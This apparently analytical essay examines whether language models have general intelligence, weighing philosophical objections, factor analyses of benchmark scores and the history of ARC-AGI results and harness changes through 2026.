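Some critics hold that general intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent if it had no body and communicated by radio. They also point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, thought that this missed the point. As he understands the objection, bodies matter because an intelligent system has to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, and Hawking, after all, had a body. That is a better objection, but it no longer excludes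 software. A program that runs its own code, reads the error message and tries again is getting feedback from its surroundings. (Whether skill learned from text carries over to controlling a robot is a separate question, about transfer.)

Daniel Story, another commenter there, objected that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, yet calls the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias when critics point out that some human tasks involve moving and handling things. Story grants that the alien on the radio may be intelligent, but says it wouldn't have general intelligence as the article defines it, because it lacks abilities that humans have.

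The Nature article could be defended on the ground that moving an arm isn't a cognitive task, and so was never part of the definition. Its defenders would then have to say where cognition ends, which is hard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel count grasping with five fingers and picking out objects in a cluttered room among the things that require intelligence, and engineers have found such things very difficult to reproduce. The charge that the definition shifts therefore has some force, though more against the phrase "almost all cognitive tasks" than against the weaker claim that models are competent across a wide range of intellectual work. *Turing cycles*, a short essay on the article, objects to a related shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people use for something close to superintelligence. It describes human-level intelligence as a grab bag of abilities, so that the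 answer to the question in the article's title is yes in one sense and no in another.

The objection about goals is that a language model waits for instructions. Chen and colleagues agree that it does, and say that even programs that write and repair software on their own usually start only when a user gives them a task. But they argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and compare the models to an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately whenever anyone asks. In their view, autonomy matters for moral responsibility.

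A reader of *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, gave the most developed rejoinder. The reader argued that a general intelligence has to work out for itself what is worth doing in open-ended situations, where nobody has specified the task. A system that can't do this has a wide range of responses, but the user has to supply the intelligence to choose among them.

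This argument conflates final goals with the subgoals that serve them. Working out that a proof needs a certain lemma, or that a bug must be in the payment code, means setting a subgoal. A second reader in the same discussion pointed out that models trained to reason at length already set themselves subgoals, keep track of them and go back when one fails. Models mostly lack final goals of their own, which the same reader put down to commercial choice, since companies don't want a product that develops its own aims. It's not obvious why this lack should count against a system's intelligence, since an employee can do brilliant work on whatever the boss assigns. It would matter for OpenAI's definition of AGI, which includes autonomy, though that definition requires working without step-by-step direction, not choosing one's own purposes.

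### Patterns and new problems

Critics have long called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine patterns from their training text without understanding it. According to Johnson, this implies that the models must fail on truly new problems, so this objection, unlike the other two, leads to a prediction. The case in Nature relied heavily on evidence against that prediction. Vannacci's *Intelligenza umana e LLM* reports that the evidence included new mathematical problems that models had solved and skills that they had carried between distant fields. A related complaint is that models have no inner picture of the world. The case in Nature set a low bar for this. By its definition, a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.

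In the Leiter Reports discussion that February, one reader argued that language models can interpolate, or fill in gaps between the examples they have seen, but can't extrapolate beyond them. He thought such a model might write a Beatles song in the style of Webern, but saw no reason to expect original proofs. Three months later, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which counts against his prediction. Another reader doubted that the distinction was usable, because a model's inputs vary in so many ways at once that almost anything new lies outside the region its examples cover.

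A weaker version of the objection could still hold if original proofs only combine known techniques, as many apparently do. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found that OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a stepping stone to the full one, used many ideas that people had already toyed with. But his first impression of the November proof was that it used completely different ones, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. Understanding AI quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March, before either proof, that his field prizes the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians were fairly sure that proving it would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Mathematicians have yet to work through the 17 million lines, so they can't say how much in them is new, or how much of that came from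 Claude. Still, if this proof counts as "recombining patterns", it's hard to see which human discoveries wouldn't.

### The lookup table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected, on both blogs, to inferring intelligence from behaviour at all. In principle, a table could list every possible typed conversation up to some length, with a sensible next reply beside each. A machine that only looked up replies in the table could pass any typed test, but nobody would call the machine intelligent, only the people who filled in the table. On his argument, then, intelligence can't consist in producing the right answers.

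No one could build the table, because 50 symbols allow $50^{1000}$ possible texts of 1,000 characters, or about $10^{1699}$, while the visible universe has roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin knows this but thinks it's irrelevant to his conceptual point that good output doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He is right, and this is a fair criticism of any definition that mentions only tasks. It is a weaker objection to inferring intelligence as the best explanation of good output, since that inference doesn't require a guarantee. A language model is vastly too small to contain the table, so the table can't explain what the model does.

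Maudlin has a second argument, which is better. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a tree. If they learned that people had spent years making convincing imitations, and that some were in the shop, a glance would no longer be enough. In the same way, he says, it is relevant that a given answer came from an unaided human being, and equally relevant that it came from a machine that engineers built to produce such answers. Bayes' rule from probability theory makes the point precise:

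$$\frac{P(I \mid B)}{P(\text{not } I \mid B)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not } I)} \times \frac{P(B \mid I)}{P(B \mid \text{not } I)}$$

Here $I$ means that the system is intelligent and $B$ is the behaviour. The left side is the odds of intelligence after seeing the behaviour, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before. Suppose an intelligent candidate is certain to pass some exam. An unintelligent human might have a one in a thousand chance of passing, and an unintelligent machine trained on most of the world's past exam papers might have a one in two chance. Passing then multiplies the odds of intelligence by 1,000 for the human and by only 2 for the machine.

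So a machine can match a person's behaviour without giving equally strong evidence of intelligence, and Chen and colleagues need more than matching performance. But the same rule also counts against Maudlin's further claim that excellent output could never be enough. He cited the table when another commenter on Daily Nous asked him whether it could. By his own fruit-shop reasoning, output could be enough if an imitator would almost never manage it. Although passing an exam doesn't meet that standard, a proof that nobody had ever written might.

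*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), one of the two letters in Nature, argues that intelligence is the best available explanation for what people do, because nobody fully knows how brains produce thought. Language models don't need that explanation, it says, because the statistical optimisation of token prediction already explains their behaviour sufficiently. On this view, to establish AGI someone would have to find behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully account for.

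No working machine could meet this demand, because everything a machine does comes from its mechanism. By the same reasoning, if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, human intelligence would no longer count as intelligence either. The explanation Vannacci has in mind, "It was trained to predict tokens", describes how the weights came about but doesn't explain why a model found one proof and missed another. Leon Bergen, one of the Nature article's four authors, told Johnson that they lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

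### The case for narrowness

*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) flatly states the opposite view, that all existing AI systems, including large language models, are domain-specific. But Rehak describes general AI as having motivation, consciousness and emotions, and very little could have counted as general by that description.

The other Nature letter, by Gary Marcus and two colleagues, rests on evidence. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims for neural networks. A longer version by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus followed, titled *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of changing what AGI has historically meant. In the older usage, which they trace through Legg and Hutter, it meant flexible competence that holds up in unfamiliar conditions. They argue that good test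 results don't establish such competence, because developers can train on the tests themselves or on close imitations. This is Chollet's complaint that money and data can buy skill. In one of their examples, a 2025 study of medical AI, models still answered correctly when key inputs were missing, presumably because they had learned something about the test itself, but became unstable under minor changes to the questions.

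Their second argument is that two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. Pigeons in a 1964 experiment learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, and nobody concludes that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. Quattrociocchi and others compared humans and language models more directly by asking both to rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the humans tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give a confident verdict, even when the input stated that the evidence was uncertain. A score for agreement would not show this difference in ability.

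The legal philosopher Brian Leiter, who runs Leiter Reports, holds that judges sometimes decide cases on policy or politics and then write opinions that mention only legal rules. Models learn from the opinions, which leave out the policy and politics, so they decide cases as law students do. A reader replied that this was ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems right, though an employer might not care about the difference. In the same discussion, another reader described a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew the animal well but placed labels such as "ear" more or less at random. One reader blamed the way developers had joined separate image and language systems, and expected a fix within one to three years.

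A single odd failure, like the possum, can't settle whether a model is generally intelligent, and neither can a single success. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and poor at others that people find easy, because it works so differently from a brain. Humans fail in odd ways too, such as falling for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a mind that didn't. But failures across a wide range of ordinary tasks would show a lack of breadth, however strange the intelligence.

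Parts of the case are also out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, and that the models' solutions to Erdős's problems mainly recombined existing techniques. Neither claim fits the Riemann proof well. Their economic evidence, such as a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, depends on how fast firms adopt the technology as well as on what it can do. Their points about reliability and misplaced confidence hold up better. These points support the conclusion that models are uneven and sometimes brittle, but not that they are narrow in the way Deep Blue was.

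### What would change their minds

Chen and colleagues argue from models' behaviour, and they discount isolated errors because people make them too. But their case would be seriously weakened if models did well only on material close to their training data and were superficial on everything else. Puzzles designed to be unfamiliar, such as the ARC-AGI tests, check for this pattern.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' conditions are robustness across environments, reliable performance in new situations, and goal-directed behaviour without constant human support. A model would meet them if it did unfamiliar work for months, with nobody setting up the tasks or correcting the results, and failed no more often than a competent person. Some smaller results would also count, such as a model reliably lowering its confidence when the evidence was thin. However, they also say that behaviour alone gives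 no insight into the underlying process, so they could reject even the months of good work as evidence.

Maudlin thinks that an intelligent system must produce its answers in a way appropriately similar to ours. Researchers can investigate how a model produces its answers by tracing the calculations inside the network. A reader on Leiter Reports cited work of this kind that suggests models represent goals and plan ahead before they answer.

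Feser (2026) says in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that no such finding would help. He compares AI to stage magic, whose methods can only simulate magic, however good the trick. He argues that algorithms respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so better performance only makes for a better simulation. He presents this as a conceptual point about the methods, not a hypothesis about the evidence, so the Riemann proof doesn't count against it. But his position also can't be used to predict which tasks the next model will fail.

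## Do test scores show one general ability or several?

People who argue that models are already general usually point to how many things a model can do. Psychologists, however, use "general intelligence" to describe a pattern in how scores differ between people. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no such link and 1 means the scores rise and fall in perfect step. They also cite studies that found the pattern in orangutans, dogs and deer.

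Spearman thought that one general ability, which he called *g*, lay behind all the scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) separates this causal claim from the statistical claim that the scores correlate, because they could correlate without a single cause, as Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated skills of equal importance, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests then share about 25 skills, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. That is close to the correlation between real people's test scores, yet nobody in this example has a general ability. Another possibility is that abilities help each other grow, as when reading builds a vocabulary that makes further reading easier. In both explanations, *g* is a useful summary of a person's scores but doesn't cause them.

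### Measuring the pattern

Researchers measure how strong the pattern is with principal component analysis or a closely related method, factor analysis. They start with a table of scores, with a row for each model (or person) and a column for each test. They rescale each column so that its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1. The total variance of $K$ tests is then $K$. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of this total as possible. The second is the best weighted sum that doesn't correlate with the first, and so on.

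If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation $r$, the best weights are equal and the answer is easy to work out. The plain sum of the columns has variance $K + K(K-1)r$, because each column contributes 1 and each of the $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs contributes $r$. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would always win. That makes each weight $1/\sqrt{K}$ and divides the variance by $K$, leaving $1 + (K-1)r$. The first component's share of the total is therefore

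$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With four tests, the share is 92.5% when $r = 0.90$ and about 57% when $r = 0.43$. Even four unrelated tests would give 25%, so a share is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the resulting table was empty, because laboratories don't report every test for every model. Only 19 models had scores on all five core tests: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science). For these 19 models, the first component explained 90% of the variance in scores and the second about 7%.

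Krakauer then dropped GPQA Diamond and analysed each period separately. The fourth column below applies the formula to the average correlation.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share if all pairs correlated equally | Share Krakauer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92.5% | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
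| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 57% | 64% |

The last row exceeds the formula because some pairs of tests correlated much more strongly than others. Krakauer attributes the rise to the laboratories all training larger networks on more data in 2023, so that their models improved at everything together. The fall, on this account, came with later reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering and did especially well on competition mathematics and hard science.

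But the 64% comes from only four models. Krakauer shuffled the scores 10,000 times to see how large the first component's share could be by chance. With seven models and four tests, the share was about 64% or more in one shuffle out of 20. By a rough calculation, the share would average about 60% for four models with unrelated scores. The last row therefore can't establish that there were two factors in that period, or even one. Krakauer concedes that the second factor is only suggestive.

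The two middle periods provide better evidence. Across all five tests, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer takes this as a sign that laboratories had begun to specialise. That may be right, but seven models is a small sample, and there is another possible explanation. As Krakauer notes, a test stops being informative once the best models approach full marks. If most scores lie between 85 and 95, chance errors account for more of the differences between models, and the correlations between tests fall even if one ability still underlies all the scores.

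Krakauer also claims that models gain in one ability at the expense of another, because after removing the first component the leftover scores correlated at −0.24 on average. The calculation would give nearly the same result without any real trade-off. Removing an equally weighted component makes each model's leftover scores add up to zero, so low scores must offset any high one. With $K$ equally correlated tests, the leftovers would correlate at $-1/(K-1)$, which is −0.25 for five tests. The correlations between particular pairs of tests are more interesting. Competition mathematics and PhD-level science still went together (0.59), as did school arithmetic and programming (0.53), while arithmetic and science were strongly opposed (−0.80). This could reflect a real difference between hard reasoning and routine execution, though the shuffling test found no second component larger than chance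 would produce.

### Larger samples and other tests

Ilić and Gignac had many more models. The published version of their paper uses scores from March 2024 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They started with 3,862 models and discarded near-copies until 591 were left. Across 12 tests the average correlation was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, against 40 to 50% in people. (The formula would give 75%. Their figure is lower partly because they allowed for a separate factor for knowledge and reading.)

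Some of this strength comes from the choice of tests. None of the 12 measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and the three tests of specialist knowledge correlated at 0.98 or more, so they measured almost the same thing. Long tests also contain less random error, and the average correlation among the six shortest fell to 0.63. Still, even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so the models' scores seem unusually closely linked. Size may be part of the reason, since models with more weights tended to score higher on the general factor, with the largest gains up to about 10 billion weights.

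An earlier analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors across 29 models: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (the skill of predicting text). According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension correlated with the other two at 0.51 and 0.43. Correlated factors may share a general factor, so the three-factor result conflicts less with Ilić and Gignac's single factor than the numbers suggest. The number of factors depends partly on the statistical model a researcher chooses.

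*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses a more varied set of tests, including ones where a model operates a computer or answers questions about videos. The first component explains about half the variance, and the second is borderline significant. Models score high on the second component if they are good at carrying out long tasks with software but relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so the component was named "Claudiness". The analysis filled gaps in the table with estimates from similar models, so the exact shares are uncertain. But the drop from 90% to about half makes it unlikely that the size of the general factor is a fixed property of language models. It depends a lot on which tests and models go into the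 table.

### Why the scores rise together

Later models are better at nearly everything, and this alone would make test scores correlate. GPT-5, for example, is better than GPT-2 at both arithmetic and history. Krakauer checked how much this mattered by fitting a straight line to each test's scores over time and keeping only the deviations from it. On the five core tests, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. So improvement over time explains only part of the general factor.

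Removing the time trend leaves other shared causes in place. Models released in the same month can differ enormously in training compute, and Epoch AI warns that more compute also raises scores across tests. Most models learn from much the same internet text, so a developer who collects more of it or cleans it better will improve its model on every subject the text covers. Thomson's example of overlapping skills applies well here. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between tests from the same category. Either a single ability or broad training data covering all the categories could explain the small gap.

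Developers also know which tests customers and journalists will look at, and they train for them. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" explanation of the general component from a "contingent" one. The deep explanation is that one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them without separate work. The contingent explanation is that each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay for work on every ability.

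Both explanations predict nearly the same table of scores. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. That analysis predates Claude's mathematical results of 2026, which could have come from general improvement or from a decision to work on mathematics. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual test that no developer has trained for, and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general component. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell which tests are unusual for it. Even a high correlation wouldn't rule out Thomson's explanation.

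### Uneven profiles

A general factor describes how models differ from each other, not how any one of them compares with a person. To compare models with people, *A Definition of AGI* adapts the tests psychologists use on people and gives a model up to ten points for each of ten abilities. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
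| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Researchers call a profile like this "jagged". Neither model scored a point on any of the memory tests, one of which asks for the plot of a film the user showed the model the previous weekend. A model can partly make up for poor memory by rereading long notes in its prompt, but *A Definition of AGI* treats such notes as a workaround that hides the weakness and becomes impractical over weeks of work. Both models scored 4 on retrieval because they recalled facts quickly but often made things up.

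Models can have uneven abilities even when their scores show a very strong general factor. Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 80 in mathematics, 30, 60 and 90 in reading, and all score 0 in storing memories. The mathematics and reading scores correlate perfectly, and the memory test drops out of the analysis because its scores don't vary. One component then explains all the variation in scores, even though none of the models can store memories. A general factor can also appear at any level of ability, as Ilić and Gignac point out for people, so finding one in a group of models doesn't show that any of them is near human level.

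The totals of 27 and 57 depend on how one combines the scores in the profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every ability the same weight, and doubts that a system unable to retain anything new can be generally intelligent, however high its other scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which multiplies the $n$ scores together and takes the $n$th root, so a single score near zero greatly lowers the result. GPT-5's working memory scores 100 for text, 0 for sound, 25 for images and 50 for combinations of these. The ordinary average is 44. Strictly, the geometric mean is zero because of the score for sound, and getting the published figure of 1.9 requires replacing that zero with a tiny positive number (about 0.0001). GPT-4 gets 0.0 on the same measure, so GPT-5's real progress with images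 has little effect on the result. *A Definition of AGI* recommends reporting the full profile alongside the total.

Dhar and colleagues note that two systems can have the same average score even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails easy ones. They propose measuring how success declines as tasks get harder.

### Human tests on machines

A test may also measure one thing in people and another in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this objection to scores from human test batteries. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) provides a good example, a game in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to remember which boxes are no longer worth opening. A language model keeps only the text in its prompt from one turn to the next, so the researchers gave each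 model a full record of its moves.

Eleven people playing the harder picture version without such a record scored 0.88 out of 1. With a record, people were nearly perfect across the versions. Several models had the record and still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the pictures, although the text contained no new information. So a low score on this game usually means poor memory in a person, but in these models it meant trouble working with images. In the same study, Haznitrama and colleagues also analysed 156 models on ten ordinary benchmarks and found one general factor.

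Measured profiles of newer models are scarce. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Burnell and colleagues illustrated their own ten-part scheme with profiles of hypothetical systems. The most useful recent attempt is *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026). Two language models rated each of 19,535 test questions from 0 to 5 on how much it required various abilities. The researchers then estimated each system's level from the demands at which it began to fail. They compare this level to the height a high-jumper can clear, which is more informative than the percentage of past jumps that succeeded.

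Prunty and colleagues profiled six systems and found that results varied more between abilities than between model families, meaning that models from different companies tended to have similar strengths and weaknesses. A general factor would look strong in this situation even though every model had the same gaps. However, the method has trouble separating the abilities, because questions that demand a lot of one usually demand a lot of others, and the researchers had to merge 16 abilities into eight. No question reached the top level of demand on any of the eight, so the profiles reveal little about the limits of the best models.

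*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes the shared gaps to training data, which mostly record what people wrote and did. Mental functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it leave a weak signal in the data, so models learn them poorly, and the usual benchmarks neglect them too. If so, training on data about human mental processes should make the profiles more even. But GPT-4 scored 0 for on-the-spot reasoning and GPT-5 scored 7, so at least some large gaps may close without such data.

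## Can models solve kinds of problem they have never met?

Critics expect language models to fail at truly new problems. The best-known check on this is ARC-AGI, a series of three tests that grew out of Chollet's puzzles. Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and holds a yearly competition.

### What each test excludes

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by making objects fall as if under gravity. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet gave each puzzle its own rule to exclude memorised answers, and only a few examples to exclude ordinary machine learning, which needs far more. For fairness, the rules rely on ideas nearly everyone shares, such as movement and counting, as Case and Danger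 explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*.

AI systems failed to solve ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. The Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that making language models larger brought little progress, and that models without a reasoning stage still did poorly in March 2026. Scores rose once systems could adapt during the test. In 2024 a system that briefly retrained on each puzzle's examples reached 53.5%, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 made further progress by reasoning at length.

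The Foundation's second test, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. It leaves out puzzles that brute force could solve, and most of its puzzles combine two or more rules. People spend about 300 seconds on each one, compared with 30 seconds for a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1. By 24 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

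Those two scores are weaker evidence than they look. The Foundation believes that recent models had trained on very large numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The Foundation's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI files store each colour as a number, and the prompt neither named the test nor explained which number stood for which colour. The model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, and both were correct.

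ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games that come with no instructions and no stated goal. The designers avoided letters, numbers, cultural conventions such as green for "go", and similarities to existing video games. They also checked the games against each other, counting two as too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The public can play 25 of the games. The Foundation keeps 55 hidden to test companies' models and another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and have mostly different mechanics.

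### One game and its scoring

In the public game cd82, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few unlabelled controls. One of them turns a container. Another dips it in paint, and the direction it faces determines which side gets the paint. The pattern in the top left corner is the target, although nothing on the screen indicates this. The player has to discover all this by trying things, then turn the container the right way before dipping it.

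The score for a level depends on how many actions the player used:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $h$ is the number of actions a human needed and $a$ is the number the model needed. If the human took 10 and the model took 100, the model scores 1% for that level. With 20 actions it would score 25%. Beating the human earns a small bonus, up to a cap. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. To save money, the Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number, so the model loses at most 4% of the credit for that level.

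Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A model that completes only the first three levels, with twice as many actions as the human, gets $0.25 \times 6/15$, or 10%. So a model can make a fair amount of progress and still get a low score.

The human standard is also higher than the average person's performance. Ten members of the public tried each game, and $h$ comes from a slightly better than average player among those who finished the level. When the Foundation says that humans can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A player who finished every level with 44% more actions than the standard would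 get about the same score.

### From below 1% to 100%

The table gives the Foundation's scores for leading models during 2026. In the "standard" column, every company's model runs in the same harness, the program around the model. In the last column, the harness uses the company's own method of keeping the model's memory.

| Published | Model | Standard harness | Provider's memory handling |
|---|---|---|---|
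| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 4 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| 4 December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 4 December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). In July, when the record was 7.8%, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. Models using the provider's memory handling saturated it in two months.

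The Foundation changed the test conditions more than once, so some rows are not directly comparable. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that at launch the Foundation measured models against the second-best of the ten human players. Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% under that standard. By April the Foundation had adopted the easier standard described above, and the model's score was 0.5%.

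The ARC-AGI-3 prompt changed around 1 June, with the Opus 4.8 test. The original prompt told models that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn, as a hint that they could leave themselves notes. GPT and Gemini models tended to miss the hint and reply with only a move. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the new prompt said explicitly that context would carry forward. The spring scores of GPT and Gemini models are therefore a poor baseline for later scores. The old prompt can't explain the early failures in general, though, because other models wrote out their reasoning in their replies and still scored below 1%.

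The biggest change came between 29 July, when OpenAI published its criticism of the harness, and 3 September, when the Foundation reported results from a second harness, the Provider Adapter, alongside the standard one. Many news stories then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and that her own outlet had made the same mistake. On the same harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large rise for two months.

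### Why the spring models failed

The early failures are informative because the Foundation recorded every move along with the model's reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 runs by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding agents compared the reasoning with a written solution for each game, and a person checked the findings.

Most often, a model identified what a control did but never combined such facts into an explanation of how the game worked. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by the fourth step that one control turned the container, and by the sixth it had detected that another applied paint. It never inferred that it should turn the container first and then dip it, and it scored zero.

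Models also mistook the games for famous ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, and in other runs models took games for Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Sokoban. Because a few shapes looked similar, the models assumed the old game's rules applied and wasted moves testing them. This is close to what critics of language models would predict, since the training data hindered the models.

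Success could also mislead a model. In one game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions even though it wrongly assumed that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept applying the same wrong theory until the run ended.

Two later models described the games in formal terms. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated the games into algebraic notation, which the Foundation's researchers had not seen a model do before. GPT-6 Astra wrote the mechanics down as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of the game, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The spring models had repeatedly failed to get from separate observations to a theory in this way. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

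### The same weights with a better memory

OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on simple games. They found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest text once the record passed 175,000 characters. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most about the last 42 frames.

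OpenAI ran the same model on the public games but kept its reasoning and summarised its older history instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. Most of its earlier work had been rediscovering what it had already found.

The Foundation originally refused to use any special harness for official scores, because it held that a general intelligence shouldn't need help from people to approach a new task. Its evidence was a test with researchers from Duke University, who built a harness for Opus 4.6 while they had access to only three of the games. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87, but left it at 0% on another called BP35. Neither game was among the three the researchers started from, so the harness's strategies seem to have happened to suit one unfamiliar game and not the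 other. The Foundation instead concluded that gains on games the builders had seen don't carry over to unseen ones, and The Decoder described TR87 as a known game.

A harness with built-in strategies is very different from one that only keeps a model's memory. Chollet accepted this distinction after OpenAI published its results. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but allows general settings that are open to every customer. He concedes that comparisons are less fair when companies use different settings, but finds this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs.

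That seems the right place to draw the line, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and a model that can do the same is more comparable to them. The standard harness is still useful for measuring how well a model copes when it has to choose its own notes, and Fable 5.2 coped quite well, scoring 81.2%.

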